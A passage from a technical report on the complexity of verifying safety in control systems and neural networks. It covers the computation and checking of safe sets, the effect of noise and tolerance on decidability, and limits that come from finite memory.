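| Question about one pass | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some allowed input give a bad output? | NP-complete |
| The same, with one input and width 4 | NP-complete |
| The same, with width 1 | polynomial time |
| The same, with a fixed number of inputs and layers | polynomial time, but W[1]-hard in the number of inputs |
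| Are two networks equivalent? Is a network monotone? | coNP-complete |
| Is there a trigger made of values from a finite list? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can weights within given tolerances lead to a bad output? | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Does some input give a bad output in a sigmoid network? | ∃ℝ-hard, and decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Does some input give a bad output in limited-precision arithmetic, with linear specifications? | NP-complete |
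| The same in fixed-point arithmetic, with exact weights, specifications about individual bits and the number of bits as part of the instance | PSPACE-complete |

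## Safe sets: the difficulty of computing them and of checking them

The standard method for computing a maximal safe set can run forever on a system with one state variable and one input, even when that set is just the states between −1 and 1. With many variables, even checking a proposed safe set can be hard. Yet control engineers have computed useful safe sets for linear systems with 20 state variables in under two seconds. The hardness results are about finding exact answers for every system in a class, which engineers often don't need.

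### Removing states round by round

The method, known as the fixed-point iteration, is the one introduced earlier, which starts with the set V₀ of all states outside the unsafe set and removes states round by round:

V(k+1) = all x in V₀ such that f(x, u) is in V(k) for some allowed u.

Dimitri Bertsekas introduced this iteration in 1972. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, explain when it converges and when it stops.

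Suppose x is the tilt of a balancing machine. The tilt doubles at each step, and a motor can correct it by at most 1, so x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u with u between −1 and 1. Tilts below −2 or above 2 are unsafe.

| Round | Condition at the right-hand end | Remaining states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x ≤ 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | 2x − 1 ≤ 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 2x − 1 ≤ 1.5 | −1.25 to 1.25 |
| 3 | 2x − 1 ≤ 1.25 | −1.125 to 1.125 |

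After k rounds the endpoint is 1 + 1/2^k, so the sets shrink towards the interval from −1 to 1 but never reach it, and the iteration never stops. That interval is the maximal safe set. At a tilt of 1, full correction gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the machine can stay there forever. From 1.1, full correction gives 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6, which is unsafe.

Stopping early doesn't give a usable safe set either. From 1.125, the best possible next tilt is 1.25, which is outside V₃. From a state in V₃, the system can stay out of the unsafe set for three steps, but it may be forced into it later. Rungger and Tabuada point out that, in general, none of these sets yields a controller that keeps the system safe for all time.

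The iteration has found the maximal safe set once a round removes no states. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves that this test is exact for a class of uncertain linear systems without inputs. If V(k+1) equals V(k), then V(k) is invariant and so lies within the maximal invariant set. The iteration never removes a state in that maximal set, so the two sets are equal.

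Whether the iteration stops can depend on the limits. If the balancing machine's safe range were −1 to 1 instead of −2 to 2, the first round would remove nothing, so the iteration would stop.

Raković and Villanueva (2017) show in *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* that, for a system without inputs, the computation is guaranteed to stop if the dynamics are polynomial and every trajectory that starts in the bounded safe region approaches a stable equilibrium in the region's interior. All these trajectories then settle near the equilibrium within the same finite number of steps, so any that leave the region do so by then. This condition may be difficult to check because it concerns the long-run behaviour of infinitely many trajectories.

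The sets can also become complicated long before the iteration stops. If the dynamics are quadratic and the limits are linear, the formulas that describe the tenth set can have degree 1,024. Raković and Villanueva avoid expanding these formulas, but their algorithm still has to minimize each one over the current set to decide whether to stop.

### Settling for a smaller set

Any controlled invariant set that avoids the unsafe set guarantees safety, even if it is not the largest. For many linear systems, one can grow such a set from the single state 0 by repeatedly computing the states from which some input leads into the current set. For the balancing machine, this gives the intervals with endpoints 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each is controlled invariant, so the computation can stop at any time. If a controllable linear system has no disturbances and its limits are polytopes (bounded regions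 with flat faces) with the origin inside, these sets approach the maximal safe set as closely as one likes.

Rungger and Tabuada's own method also handles disturbances. It starts with a set that contains the maximal safe set and shrinks it in rounds, but requires each next state to stay inside the current set by a margin ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the endpoints for the balancing machine are 2, 1.45, 1.175, 1.0375 and 0.96875. The method stops when a round moves the endpoint by at most ρ, here in the fourth round. The resulting set is controlled invariant and covers almost 97 per cent of the maximal safe set.

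They also compute a set that always contains the maximal one, so if it is empty, no safe set exists. This larger set is controlled invariant only if the system may slightly exceed its limits. With a tolerance of 0.01, the balancing machine's motor would have to be able to correct by 1.02.

Approximation can also work for nonlinear systems. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) gives an algorithm for systems in which the input enters linearly. The algorithm always stops and returns a controlled invariant set that is nearly maximal. It returns an empty set only if no set is controlled invariant with a certain margin, so an empty result does not rule out a safe set without that margin.

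### Which answers have finite proofs

For general systems, no algorithm can decide whether a given state belongs to the maximal safe set. The universal iterated network described earlier is an example, since it is a control system whose input has no effect.

Under mild conditions, every state outside the maximal safe set has a finite proof that it is outside. If the system has no inputs, the proof is a trajectory from that state to the unsafe set; otherwise, it must show that every choice by the controller fails. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* proves that, if the iteration converges to the maximal safe set, disturbances can force a failure from any state outside that set within N steps, whatever the controller does, where N depends on the state. For a tilt of 1.1, N is 4.

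Convergence can fail if the controller has infinitely many options. Suppose the controller must set a timer to some whole number, and the system fails when the timer runs out. The controller can survive for any finite number of steps, so the iteration never removes the starting state, even though the system eventually fails whatever number the controller picks. This cannot happen if the dynamics are continuous and the sets of safe states and allowed inputs are bounded and include their boundaries.

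A state in the maximal safe set may have no finite proof that it is safe. If every such state had one, membership would be decidable. Many states do have a proof, in the form of a controlled invariant set that contains the state and avoids the unsafe set. Barrier functions and learned certificates, covered in a later section, describe such sets.

### Checking a proposed safe set

Checking a proposed set means deciding whether, from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set. Villanueva and Houska (2026) prove in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* that this is hard for linear systems, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), when the set is a polytope described by a list of inequalities. The check is hard even though it involves only a single step and looks much easier than finding a set. The fixed-point iteration has to answer the same question in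 its first round, when it tests whether V₁ equals V₀.

The check is easy when a list of vertices describes the same polytope. Per-Olof Gutman and Michael Cwikel showed in 1986 that it is enough to find a suitable input at each vertex. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, and because the dynamics are linear and the sets are convex, the same weighted average of the vertices' inputs works at that point. Each vertex requires one linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve.

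The cube shows why the description matters. In n dimensions, the cube of points whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1 has two inequalities per coordinate but 2^n vertices:

| Dimension | Inequalities | Vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 60 | about 1.07 billion |

The size of an instance is the length of its description, so the vertex method takes polynomial time when the instance lists the vertices but exponential time when it lists only the inequalities. Villanueva and Houska's theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, no method takes polynomial time on every list of inequalities.

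Their proof starts from the question of whether a cube lies inside the convex hull of a given list of points, that is, whether every point of the cube is a weighted average of the listed points. Robert Freund and James Orlin showed in 1985 that this type of containment problem is coNP-complete. The translation uses a system whose state has two parts, p and q, with n numbers each. The input is a list of weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The dynamics are:

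- next p = 0
- next q = p − (the average of the listed points with the chosen weights)

The proposed safe set contains the states with p in the cube and q = 0. The next p is always in the cube, and the next q is zero only if the weighted average equals p. The set is therefore controlled invariant exactly when every point of the cube is a weighted average of the listed points.

In two dimensions, if the listed points are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), the corner (1, 1) of the square is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). The other corners are also midpoints of listed points, so the set is controlled invariant. If we replace each 2 with 1.5, the corner (1, 1) is no longer a weighted average of the listed points. The coordinates of each listed point then add up to at most 1.5, so those of any weighted average do too, but the corner's add up to 2.

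That argument is a short proof of a no answer, consisting of one bad state and one inequality that shows why no input works there. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees a similarly short proof whenever the proposed set is not controlled invariant, so the problem is in coNP. A yes answer need not have a short proof unless NP equals coNP.

The system in the proof is unusual because it erases p at every step. Villanueva and Houska sketch how to change the numbers slightly to make the system controllable and give the proposed set full dimension, which suggests that the hardness does not depend on these unusual features.

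Computing the maximal safe set exactly is therefore hard too. A polytope is controlled invariant if and only if it equals the largest controlled invariant set inside it, so an algorithm that computed the largest set could also check whether a proposed polytope is controlled invariant. Before this theorem, *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) attributed the difficulty for linear systems mainly to iterations that never stop. The theorem shows that even a single iteration can be hard.

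### When the control law comes with the set

In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Each plan must end in a controlled invariant set so that the controller can always make another plan. Engineers often construct this set using a precomputed control law and describe it by inequalities. Villanueva and Houska conclude that verifying such sets is, in general, inherently hard.

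The theorem applies when the verifier gets the set without a control law. Checking is easier if the verifier can also use a linear control law u = Kx. The next state is then (A + BK)x, so the verifier does not have to search for inputs. For each inequality that defines the set, it solves one linear program to find the worst value over the set. It checks the limits on the inputs in the same way if they are also inequalities. For the cube in 30 dimensions, checking the set itself takes 60 linear programs instead of a billion.

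Fiacchini and Alamir (2017) use a similar simplification in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*. They choose a simple shape, such as a box, and look for the largest scaled copy from which suitable inputs can return the system to that copy after N steps. Their condition in effect requires these inputs to be linear functions of the starting state. This is stricter than safety requires, but it turns the search into a single linear program. The states that can reach the scaled copy within N steps, together with their weighted averages, then form a controlled invariant set.

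This works well for the balancing machine. With the rule u = −x, the next tilt is 2x − x = x, so a tilt between −1 and 1 stays in that interval and the motor never exceeds its limit. A single linear program finds this interval, which the fixed-point iteration approaches but never reaches.

The linear program took 1.71 seconds for a system with 20 state variables and 10 inputs over a horizon of 15 steps. Listing the vertices of the box could have required more than a million linear programs. Fiacchini and Alamir (2018) extended the demonstration to 30 state variables and 15 inputs in *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy*. In a separate speed test with a horizon of two steps, their condition took less than 12 seconds for 40 state variables, while a method that used the vertices took more than 160 seconds for 15 state variables.

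The restriction to linear rules made little difference in their tests. For 1,000 random systems with up to 12 state variables, the relative error between the scale they found and the largest possible one was mostly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹², which may be only rounding.

There is less evidence that the resulting sets come close to the maximal safe set in high dimensions. Fiacchini and Alamir built their large examples from independent two-variable systems so that they would know the maximal safe set. In the 2018 example they hid this structure with a random change of coordinates, but they aligned the starting box with it. An engineer with an ordinary 30-variable system would have no such structure to guide the choice of starting box.

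The titles "is easy" and "is coNP-complete" do not contradict each other, because the two papers address different problems. Villanueva and Houska require a correct yes or no answer to whether any given polytope is controlled invariant. Fiacchini and Alamir choose the set themselves, and their method may fail to recognise a set that is controlled invariant.

A simple rule can help with the system from the hardness proof, but it can also fail. For any point (p₁, p₂) in the square, giving the listed points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) the weights (1 + p₁)/4, (1 − p₁)/4, (1 + p₂)/4 and (1 − p₂)/4 produces the average (p₁, p₂). These four formulas cover the whole square, and in n dimensions 2n similar formulas cover a cube with 2^n corners.

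If the listed points are instead the square's own corners, every point of the square is still a weighted average of them, so the set is still controlled invariant. But the weight on the corner (1, 1) must be 1 at that corner and 0 at the other three, and no affine function has these values. The two diagonals of a square have the same midpoint, so an affine function's values at the ends of one diagonal have the same sum as its values at the ends of the other. Here the sums would be 1 and 0. A verifier that considered only affine rules would miss this safe set, although it would never accept an unsafe one.

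Checking vertices is no longer enough when the dynamics are a neural network. A network with two ReLU units can compute 1.5 − 1.5|x|, which maps both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 to zero but maps zero to 1.5, outside the interval. To check that a network maps a polytope into itself, one has to verify that its output after a single pass satisfies each of the polytope's inequalities for every input in the polytope. This check is coNP-complete even for the cube of points with coordinates between 0 and 1. The extra unit g in the earlier clause-counting network is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise reaches 1. A network with the outputs 2g, 0, …, 0 therefore maps the cube into itself exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, since 2g reaches 2 if the formula is satisfiable.

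### Grids and the curse of dimensionality

For nonlinear systems, engineers often divide the state space into a grid of cells and run the fixed-point iteration on the cells. The iteration always stops, because there are finitely many cells and every round except the last removes at least one. With 100 cells per axis, two state variables require 10,000 cells and ten require 10²⁰. A computer that processed a billion cells per second would need over 3,000 years for a single round.

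This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality, Richard Bellman's term. The calculation applies to gridding, so it doesn't prove that safe sets are intractable in high dimensions, although it is sometimes cited as proof. Fiacchini and Alamir used no grid for their 20-variable system, which would have needed 10⁴⁰ cells. Problems can also be hard in few dimensions. For example, reachability is undecidable for iterated networks with only three state variables.

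Sometimes the extra dimensions come from how the problem is formulated. If a car responds to steering commands only after a delay, the usual approach adds the pending commands to the state. With two state variables, one input and a delay of ten steps, the state then has 12 variables. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* avoids iterating over all 12 by using the pending commands to predict the state ten steps ahead. The predicted state has only two variables and follows linear dynamics with no delay, so the iteration runs on those two. A few further constraints then recover the exact maximal safe set for all 12.

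### A lower bound for every algorithm that samples

In some settings, no algorithm avoids the exponential growth. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, consider systems whose next state is random. Each step has a cost, and a discount factor α below 1 reduces the weight of later costs. The task is to compute the lowest achievable expected total cost from every starting state, to within an error ε. If states near the unsafe set have high costs, this total measures how dangerous each starting state is.

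The algorithm can only query the cost or the transition probability density at points of its choice, and these functions are known to change at a limited rate. Chow and Tsitsiklis prove that, for n state variables, m inputs and an error of ε, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to (1/ε)^(2n+m). The exponent is 2n + m because the density depends on the current state, the next state and the input. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2⁷ = 128 with three state variables and one input, and by about four million with ten state variables and two inputs.

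The proof uses an adversary argument. Suppose we divide all possible queries into small cells, and the algorithm makes too few queries to visit most of them. The adversary changes the density slightly in some of the unvisited cells so that low-cost states become more likely. The algorithm gets the same replies from both systems, so it gives the same answer for both. Their true costs differ by more than 2ε, so the answer must be off by more than ε for at least one of them.

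Unlike the coNP-completeness theorem, this bound doesn't depend on the conjecture that P differs from NP, and it would hold even if arithmetic took no time. Grid methods exceed this number of queries by at most a constant factor, so they are close to optimal in this setting.

However, the setting excludes algorithms that can read the matrices of a linear system. It also excludes algorithms that pick their queries at random, because the adversary has to know which cells the algorithm will skip. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a smaller exponent for smoother functions.

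The bound applies to calculating the costs, which is a different task from finding a good controller. The 1989 paper argued briefly that the bound also covered finding near-optimal controllers. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, acknowledged that this argument was insufficient but still thought the claim was probably true.

Discounted costs also measure safety imperfectly. With α = 0.99, a failure after 1,000 steps has a weight of about 0.00004, so an approximate answer may not distinguish a system that fails then from one that never fails.

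### Controllers that cannot see the state

The controllers so far have known the exact state, but a robot with a noisy camera may know only how likely each state is. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning under partial observation is undecidable. The 2003 journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, applies the result to agents that act for an infinite or indefinite time with only probabilistic information about the state. No algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same holds for plans to avoid certain states.

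The difficulty arises because the agent must plan using its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each state. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, even if the system has only finitely many states and actions.

A belief can store information even in a system with only two hidden states. Let b be the probability of being in state 1, and suppose the agent observes nothing. Action A moves the system from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/2 and leaves state 2 unchanged, so b becomes b/2. Action B does the reverse, so b becomes b/2 + 1/2. In binary, A inserts a 0 right after the point and B inserts a 1. Starting from b = 0, the actions B, A, B give 0.1, 0.01 and 0.101. The belief now records the entire history of actions, much as a single clock or network coordinate stores a counter or a tape in the earlier constructions.

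The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which are systems of this kind with letters in place of actions. The question is whether some word leads to an accepting state with probability above a threshold. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) shows that no algorithm can decide this, even when the automaton is fixed, has 11 states, and only the starting probabilities vary. An agent that must choose a list of actions without observing anything faces the same question.

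The problem becomes decidable if the agent has a fixed number of steps, because there are only finitely many plans to compare. If the goal is a discounted total reward, an algorithm can approximate the best value to any accuracy by ignoring the distant future, but comparing that value exactly with a threshold remains undecidable.

Demanding certainty also makes the problem decidable when there are finitely many states, actions and observations. If a plan must never reach an unsafe state, it matters only which states are possible, not how probable they are. Rintanen (2012), in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, studies plans that stay within desired states forever and leaves out probabilities because of the undecidability result. The fixed-point iteration can run on sets of possible states, and it always stops because there are finitely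 many such sets, about a million for a system with 20 states. But if the sensors are so noisy that they never rule out an unsafe state, no plan can meet the requirement, even if some plan would almost certainly be safe.

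## Does noise or tolerance make the problems solvable?

Noise can make reachability decidable, but not always. An algorithm can decide reachability if a system's state stays within fixed limits and sufficiently small disturbances never change whether it reaches a target. If the state can grow without limit, some systems correct their own errors and can simulate a Turing machine forever despite noise. Neither noise nor a safety margin removes the exponential worst cases.

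### The argument from exactness

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, describe a "folklore conjecture" that undecidability comes from extreme sensitivity to small changes and never occurs in real systems. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The undecidability proofs store an unlimited memory in a few exact real numbers.
2. Every physical system has noise.
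3. Noise destroys all but the first few digits of a stored number.
4. A real system therefore has too little memory to simulate a Turing machine, so an algorithm can decide what it reaches.

The iterated networks described earlier, for example, store a tape in base-4 digits. A disturbance of one millionth can change every digit after about the tenth, so only about ten symbols on each side of the reading head are reliable. Asarin and Bouajjani model this by letting noise rewrite any symbol more than n cells from the head before each step. With n = 10, a machine with ten internal states and three tape symbols has 10 · 3²¹, or about 105 billion, combinations of internal state and unaffected symbols, and an algorithm can search them all.

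This works because the noise level is known. If the noise can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of digits is enough, and the argument needs a more careful definition.

### Noise at every step

In Asarin and Bouajjani's perturbed system, the state after x can be any point less than ε away from f(x), where f is the exact rule. The perturbed system has all the trajectories of the exact one and more. Asarin and Bouajjani call a system robust if every target it can reach however small the noise is can also be reached without noise.

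A rule halves a number between 0 and 1 at each step. Starting at 0.45, the exact trajectory is 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and so on, which never reaches 0.75 or 0. Small noise does not make 0.75 reachable, but any noise makes 0 reachable, because once the state is smaller than the noise bound ε, a disturbance can push it to 0.

To prove that 0.75 is unreachable, an algorithm can divide the interval into boxes of width 0.1. It draws an arrow from one box to another if some point of the first lands less than 0.1 from the second. The starting box runs from 0.4 to 0.5, and every path from it stays in the boxes between 0 and 0.5. These boxes form an invariant set, even with noise of up to 0.1, so the system can't reach 0.75.

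A general algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One simulates the exact system and stops if it reaches the target. The other uses finer and finer grids and stops when a grid has no path from start to target. Reachability is decidable for robust systems because one of the two searches must stop. For the target 0, neither search stops.

The state space must be bounded so that each grid has finitely many boxes. Martin Fränzle had published a similar result for hybrid automata in 1999. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) explains that if the variables stay within bounds, an algorithm that allows for some noise can compute a number of jumps large enough to cover everything the exact system reaches.

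*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) gives a new proof of Asarin and Bouajjani's result for a larger class of systems, because Blanc and Bournez found a step of the original proof ambiguous. The new proof covers any computable rule that maps rational points to rational points in a closed box and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. ReLU networks with rational weights that map such a box into itself satisfy these conditions. Blanc and Bournez also show that if a robust system cannot reach a target, an algorithm can find an invariant set that proves this, with some margin for noise.

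Robustness is sufficient for decidability but not necessary. The halving rule is not robust, because small noise changes the answer for the target 0, yet simple algebra decides whether the rule reaches any given target. Asking whether small noise changes the answer to one particular safety question is more useful than requiring robustness for every possible target.

### Noise alone does not make reachability decidable

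Suppose we do not assume robustness and simply ask whether a system can reach a target under arbitrarily small noise. Asarin and Bouajjani proved that this question is undecidable too. Their proof adds a height h to a map that simulates a Turing machine. The height starts at 2, and the exact system never changes it. Two further rules apply:

- If the machine halts, the trajectory ends and never reaches the target.
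- If the height falls to 1 or below, the system jumps straight to the target.

Without noise the height stays at 2, so the target is unreachable. With noise of 0.001, the height can drift down to 1 in slightly more than 1,000 steps. A machine that halts after 300 steps does so before the height can reach 1, provided the noise is also too small to disturb the simulation. If the machine never halts, the height can eventually reach 1, however small the noise. The target is therefore reachable under arbitrarily small noise exactly when the machine never halts.

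For exact systems, simulation can confirm that a system is unsafe, but no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe system. By contrast, on a bounded state space, the grid search can confirm the safety of every system that stays safe under some positive amount of noise, though it may run forever on the others. This helps with certification, because a system that would become unsafe under the slightest disturbance is a poor candidate for approval.

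Random noise does not make the problem easier either, in the limit where the noise shrinks towards zero. In *Noisy Turing Machines*, Asarin and Collins studied machines whose tapes undergo small random changes. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), the power of these machines corresponds to the class Π₂⁰, which includes questions harder than the halting problem, such as whether a program halts on every input. The difficulty again comes from taking the limit, and real noise does not shrink towards zero.

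### The price of precision

Blanc and Bournez relate the complexity of deciding reachability in robust systems to how much noise leaves the answers unchanged. Let n be the number of bits needed to write down the starting state and the target. If, for some polynomial p, noise of size 2^(−p(n)) never changes the answer, and the system's rule takes polynomial time to compute, then reachability is in PSPACE.

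A grid with p bits of precision in each of d variables has about 2^(dp) boxes, but naming one takes only about dp bits. To check for a path of at most 2^t steps between two boxes, a program can try every box as the midpoint and check the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory. The search uses polynomial memory but can take a very long time.

Blanc and Bournez also proved that every problem in PSPACE reduces to reachability for such a system, so the bound is tight. Blanc extended the PSPACE-completeness result, in both discrete and continuous time, to problems in which the algorithm receives real numbers or functions to whatever precision it requests. Polynomial time is enough under a different assumption, that cutting off trajectories after a polynomial length or time never changes the answer.

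The PSPACE bound assumes that the required precision grows only polynomially. Robustness alone guarantees some positive noise level for each question, but that level could be so small that writing it down takes more than polynomially many bits.

### Answering "unsafe if perturbed by δ"

A verifier can also avoid the boundary cases by giving a less exact answer. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) let it judge a statement either "true" or "false if made stricter by δ". For a statement that a system is safe, the second verdict means some perturbation controlled by δ would make the system unsafe. When both verdicts are correct, the verifier may give either.

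In the braking cart example from the start of the report, a cart 9 metres from the wall and moving at v m/s is safe if 9 − vt + t² ≥ 0 for every t between 0 and 10. The smallest value of this expression is 9 − v²/4. With δ = 0.01, the stricter statement requires this value to be at least 0.01.

| Speed (m/s) | Smallest distance (m) | Permitted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.2975 | safe |
| 5.999 | about 0.003 | either |
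| 6 | 0 | either |
| 6.1 | −0.3025 | unsafe if perturbed |

A numerical method can always produce a permitted verdict. It estimates the smallest distance with an error below 0.005. If the estimate is above 0.005, the true distance is positive and the method answers "safe". Otherwise the true distance is below 0.01, so the stricter statement is false. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) states the general principle that no algorithm can always determine whether a quantity is positive, but an algorithm can always choose correctly between "above 0" and "below δ" because the two ranges overlap.

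A "safe" verdict is always correct, and a false alarm can occur only when the system is within δ of failing its requirement. An engineer who gets an alarm can reduce δ and try again, but at exactly 6 m/s no choice of δ guarantees a "safe" verdict.

The relaxed problem is also decidable with sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations. Without the relaxation, adding the sine function to real arithmetic makes even simple existence claims undecidable, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, so Matiyasevich's theorem applies. The relaxed problem is NP-complete for existence claims with sines and exponentials, and PSPACE-complete with suitable differential equations.

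However, every variable must have a bounded range, including time. Gao and colleagues prove that the general problem is still undecidable without these bounds or without the tolerance δ. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the same approach to hybrid systems, also within bounds. This approach can therefore prove that a controller is safe for a fixed time, such as an hour, but not that it is safe if it runs indefinitely.

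### Machines that correct their own errors

Some systems keep their memory despite noise. Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu proved in 2008 that a smooth map of three variables can simulate any Turing machine forever, even with errors. Graça and Zhong (2021) restate the theorem precisely in *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations can robustly simulate Turing machines*. For any δ < ε < 1/2, if the initial state is wrong by at most ε and the map is wrong by at most δ at every step, the state stays within ε of the correct one after any number of steps.

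The trick is to store the tape as a whole number instead of a fraction. Different tapes then have codes at least 1 apart, so the system can correct a small error by moving the state towards the nearest whole number. One correcting function is

σ(x) = x − 0.2·sin(2πx).

The function leaves whole numbers unchanged and maps 5.25 to 5.05 and 5.05 to about 4.988. If the error is at most 1/4, each application reduces it to at most about 26 per cent of its size. If noise adds up to 0.1 after each application, an error of 0.25 becomes at most about 0.164, then 0.142, and eventually settles below 0.135, even if the noise never stops.

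This does not contradict Asarin and Bouajjani's theorem, because the state here can grow without limit. A tape with 100 binary symbols, written in base 3 to leave a digit for blanks, can need a number as large as 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 · 10⁴⁷. If one unit were a micrometre, the variable's range would be far wider than the observable universe. In a bounded region, the codes of some tapes must be arbitrarily close together, because infinitely many codes cannot all stay a fixed distance apart.

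Graça and Zhong reduced the number of variables to one for maps and two for differential equations, so problems with few variables can be undecidable even with noise. Decidability depends instead on whether the variables' ranges are limited, as they are for most physical quantities.

### Tubes of trajectories

Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, define robustness differently from Asarin and Bouajjani. They count a mode as reachable only if a whole "tube" of similar trajectories leads to it, so a single trajectory that needs perfect timing is not enough. They prove that reachability remains undecidable for rectangular automata under this definition, and also when all the automaton's conditions are strict inequalities, so that it cannot test whether two values are exactly equal.

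Their proof stores a counter in the delays between a signal and two later events. For a counter value of 0, both delays lie between 0.5 and 1, say 0.6 and 0.9. To add one, the automaton requires the next pair of delays to lie strictly between half the first delay and half the second, here between 0.3 and 0.45. Delays of 0.33 and 0.42 would work, as would slightly different ones. To subtract one, the automaton requires the new delays to lie between twice the first and twice the second. From 0.33 and 0.42, that means between 0.66 and 0.84.

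The permitted range can keep shrinking, but it never reaches zero width. A halting computation has finitely many steps, so some positive timing error is acceptable at every step. That error may be tiny for a long computation, and no single positive value works for every machine.

Henzinger and Raskin's definition requires that a trajectory into the target survive small errors. Asarin and Bouajjani's requires instead that if no trajectory reaches the target, small errors do not create one. This second requirement lets the grid search confirm safety, but strict inequalities are not enough to guarantee that it holds.

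Abou El Wafa and Platzer also use strict inequalities to exclude conditions that no physical controller could check, replacing a test such as x = v with v − 0.1 < x < v + 0.1. As described earlier, this makes every true reachability claim in their logic provable. This result helps an engineer prove that a robot can reach its charging station, but not that the robot will never hit a wall.

Henzinger and Raskin concluded that undecidability is intrinsic to systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, not a result of exact measurement. This conclusion is too strong if the noise has a known minimum size. They acknowledge in a footnote that dividing time or space into steps of a fixed size often makes the problem decidable.

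### Knowing whether a system is robust

In general, an engineer cannot check that a system is robust before running the decision algorithm. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* states that no algorithm can decide whether a hybrid automaton is robust, and Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for their own definition of robustness in any undecidable theory.

For classes in which exact reachability is undecidable, no algorithm can recognise whether a question about a single start and target is robust. Noise only adds trajectories, so it can make an unreachable target reachable but never the reverse. If a question is not robust, its exact answer must therefore be "unreachable". An algorithm that recognised robust questions could then decide every question by running the two searches on the robust ones and answering "unreachable" to the rest.

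The engineer can start both searches without knowing in advance whether the system has a margin, and any answer the searches give is correct. But if both are still running after a month, nobody can tell whether the system lacks a margin or the searches need more time.

Fixing the noise level ε in advance also removes this difficulty. If the rule stretches distances by at most a factor of L, Blanc and Bournez's proof uses a grid finer than ε by a factor of about 2L + 2. If this grid has no path to the target, the system is safe, even with a small amount of noise. If it has a path, noise of size ε could take the system to the target. One of these two cases always applies, with no limit on the number of steps. Much of the argument from exactness therefore holds when the states are bounded and the tolerance is fixed at every step.

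The grid may still be too large to search. With four variables between 0 and 1, noise of 0.001 and L = 4, the boxes must have a half-width of about 0.0001. This gives about 5,000 boxes per axis and more than 600 trillion in total. With eight variables, the total is about 4 · 10²⁹.

### A fixed margin leaves verification NP-hard

Tolerance helps less when the original problem is NP-hard instead of undecidable. Bournez and colleagues study a version of neural network verification with a margin δ. The verifier must return "yes" if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the bad region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. In all other cases, it may return either.

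They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with any common smooth activation function, including the sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU). The result also holds for iterated networks if the limit on the number of steps is written in unary.

The hardness proof replaces each layer of a width-4 ReLU network with smooth units. Four units carry the current values forward, and two approximate the ReLU. The total error can be kept to δ/4. With δ = 0.04, an output that was within 0.04 of the bad region is now within 0.05, and one that was more than 0.08 away is still more than 0.07 away. The "yes" and "no" cases remain separate, so a fast algorithm for the smooth network would also solve the original problem.

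This happens for the same reason that the clause-counting network's output was hard to estimate. The network's highest values for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by at least 1, so they can still be told apart under a small tolerance. The problem is hard because there are exponentially many combinations to search, not because the output must be measured accurately.

The effect of tolerance also depends on where it applies. Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the worst output of an exact iterated network to within any error below 1/4 is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. The network can still store its tape with perfect precision because only the final answer is approximate. In Asarin and Bouajjani's model, noise disturbs the stored tape at every step. Adding a margin to the unsafe set while leaving the dynamics exact therefore does not meet the conditions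 of Asarin and Bouajjani's theorem.

### Computers with finite memory

A simpler reply to undecidability is that no real computer has unlimited memory. Like the system of on-off switches described earlier, a digital controller with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If its surroundings also have finitely many states, an algorithm can search every state of the combined system, so every reachability question about that system is decidable. This reply is correct and applies to any neural network that runs on a digital chip.

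The number of configurations limits its practical value. Suppose the state of an iterated network consists of 64-bit numbers, and a very fast computer can check 10¹⁸ states per second.

| Numbers in the state | Bits | Configurations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.8 · 10¹⁹ | 18 seconds |
| 2 | 128 | 3.4 · 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 4 | 256 | 1.2 · 10⁷⁷ | 4 · 10⁵¹ years |

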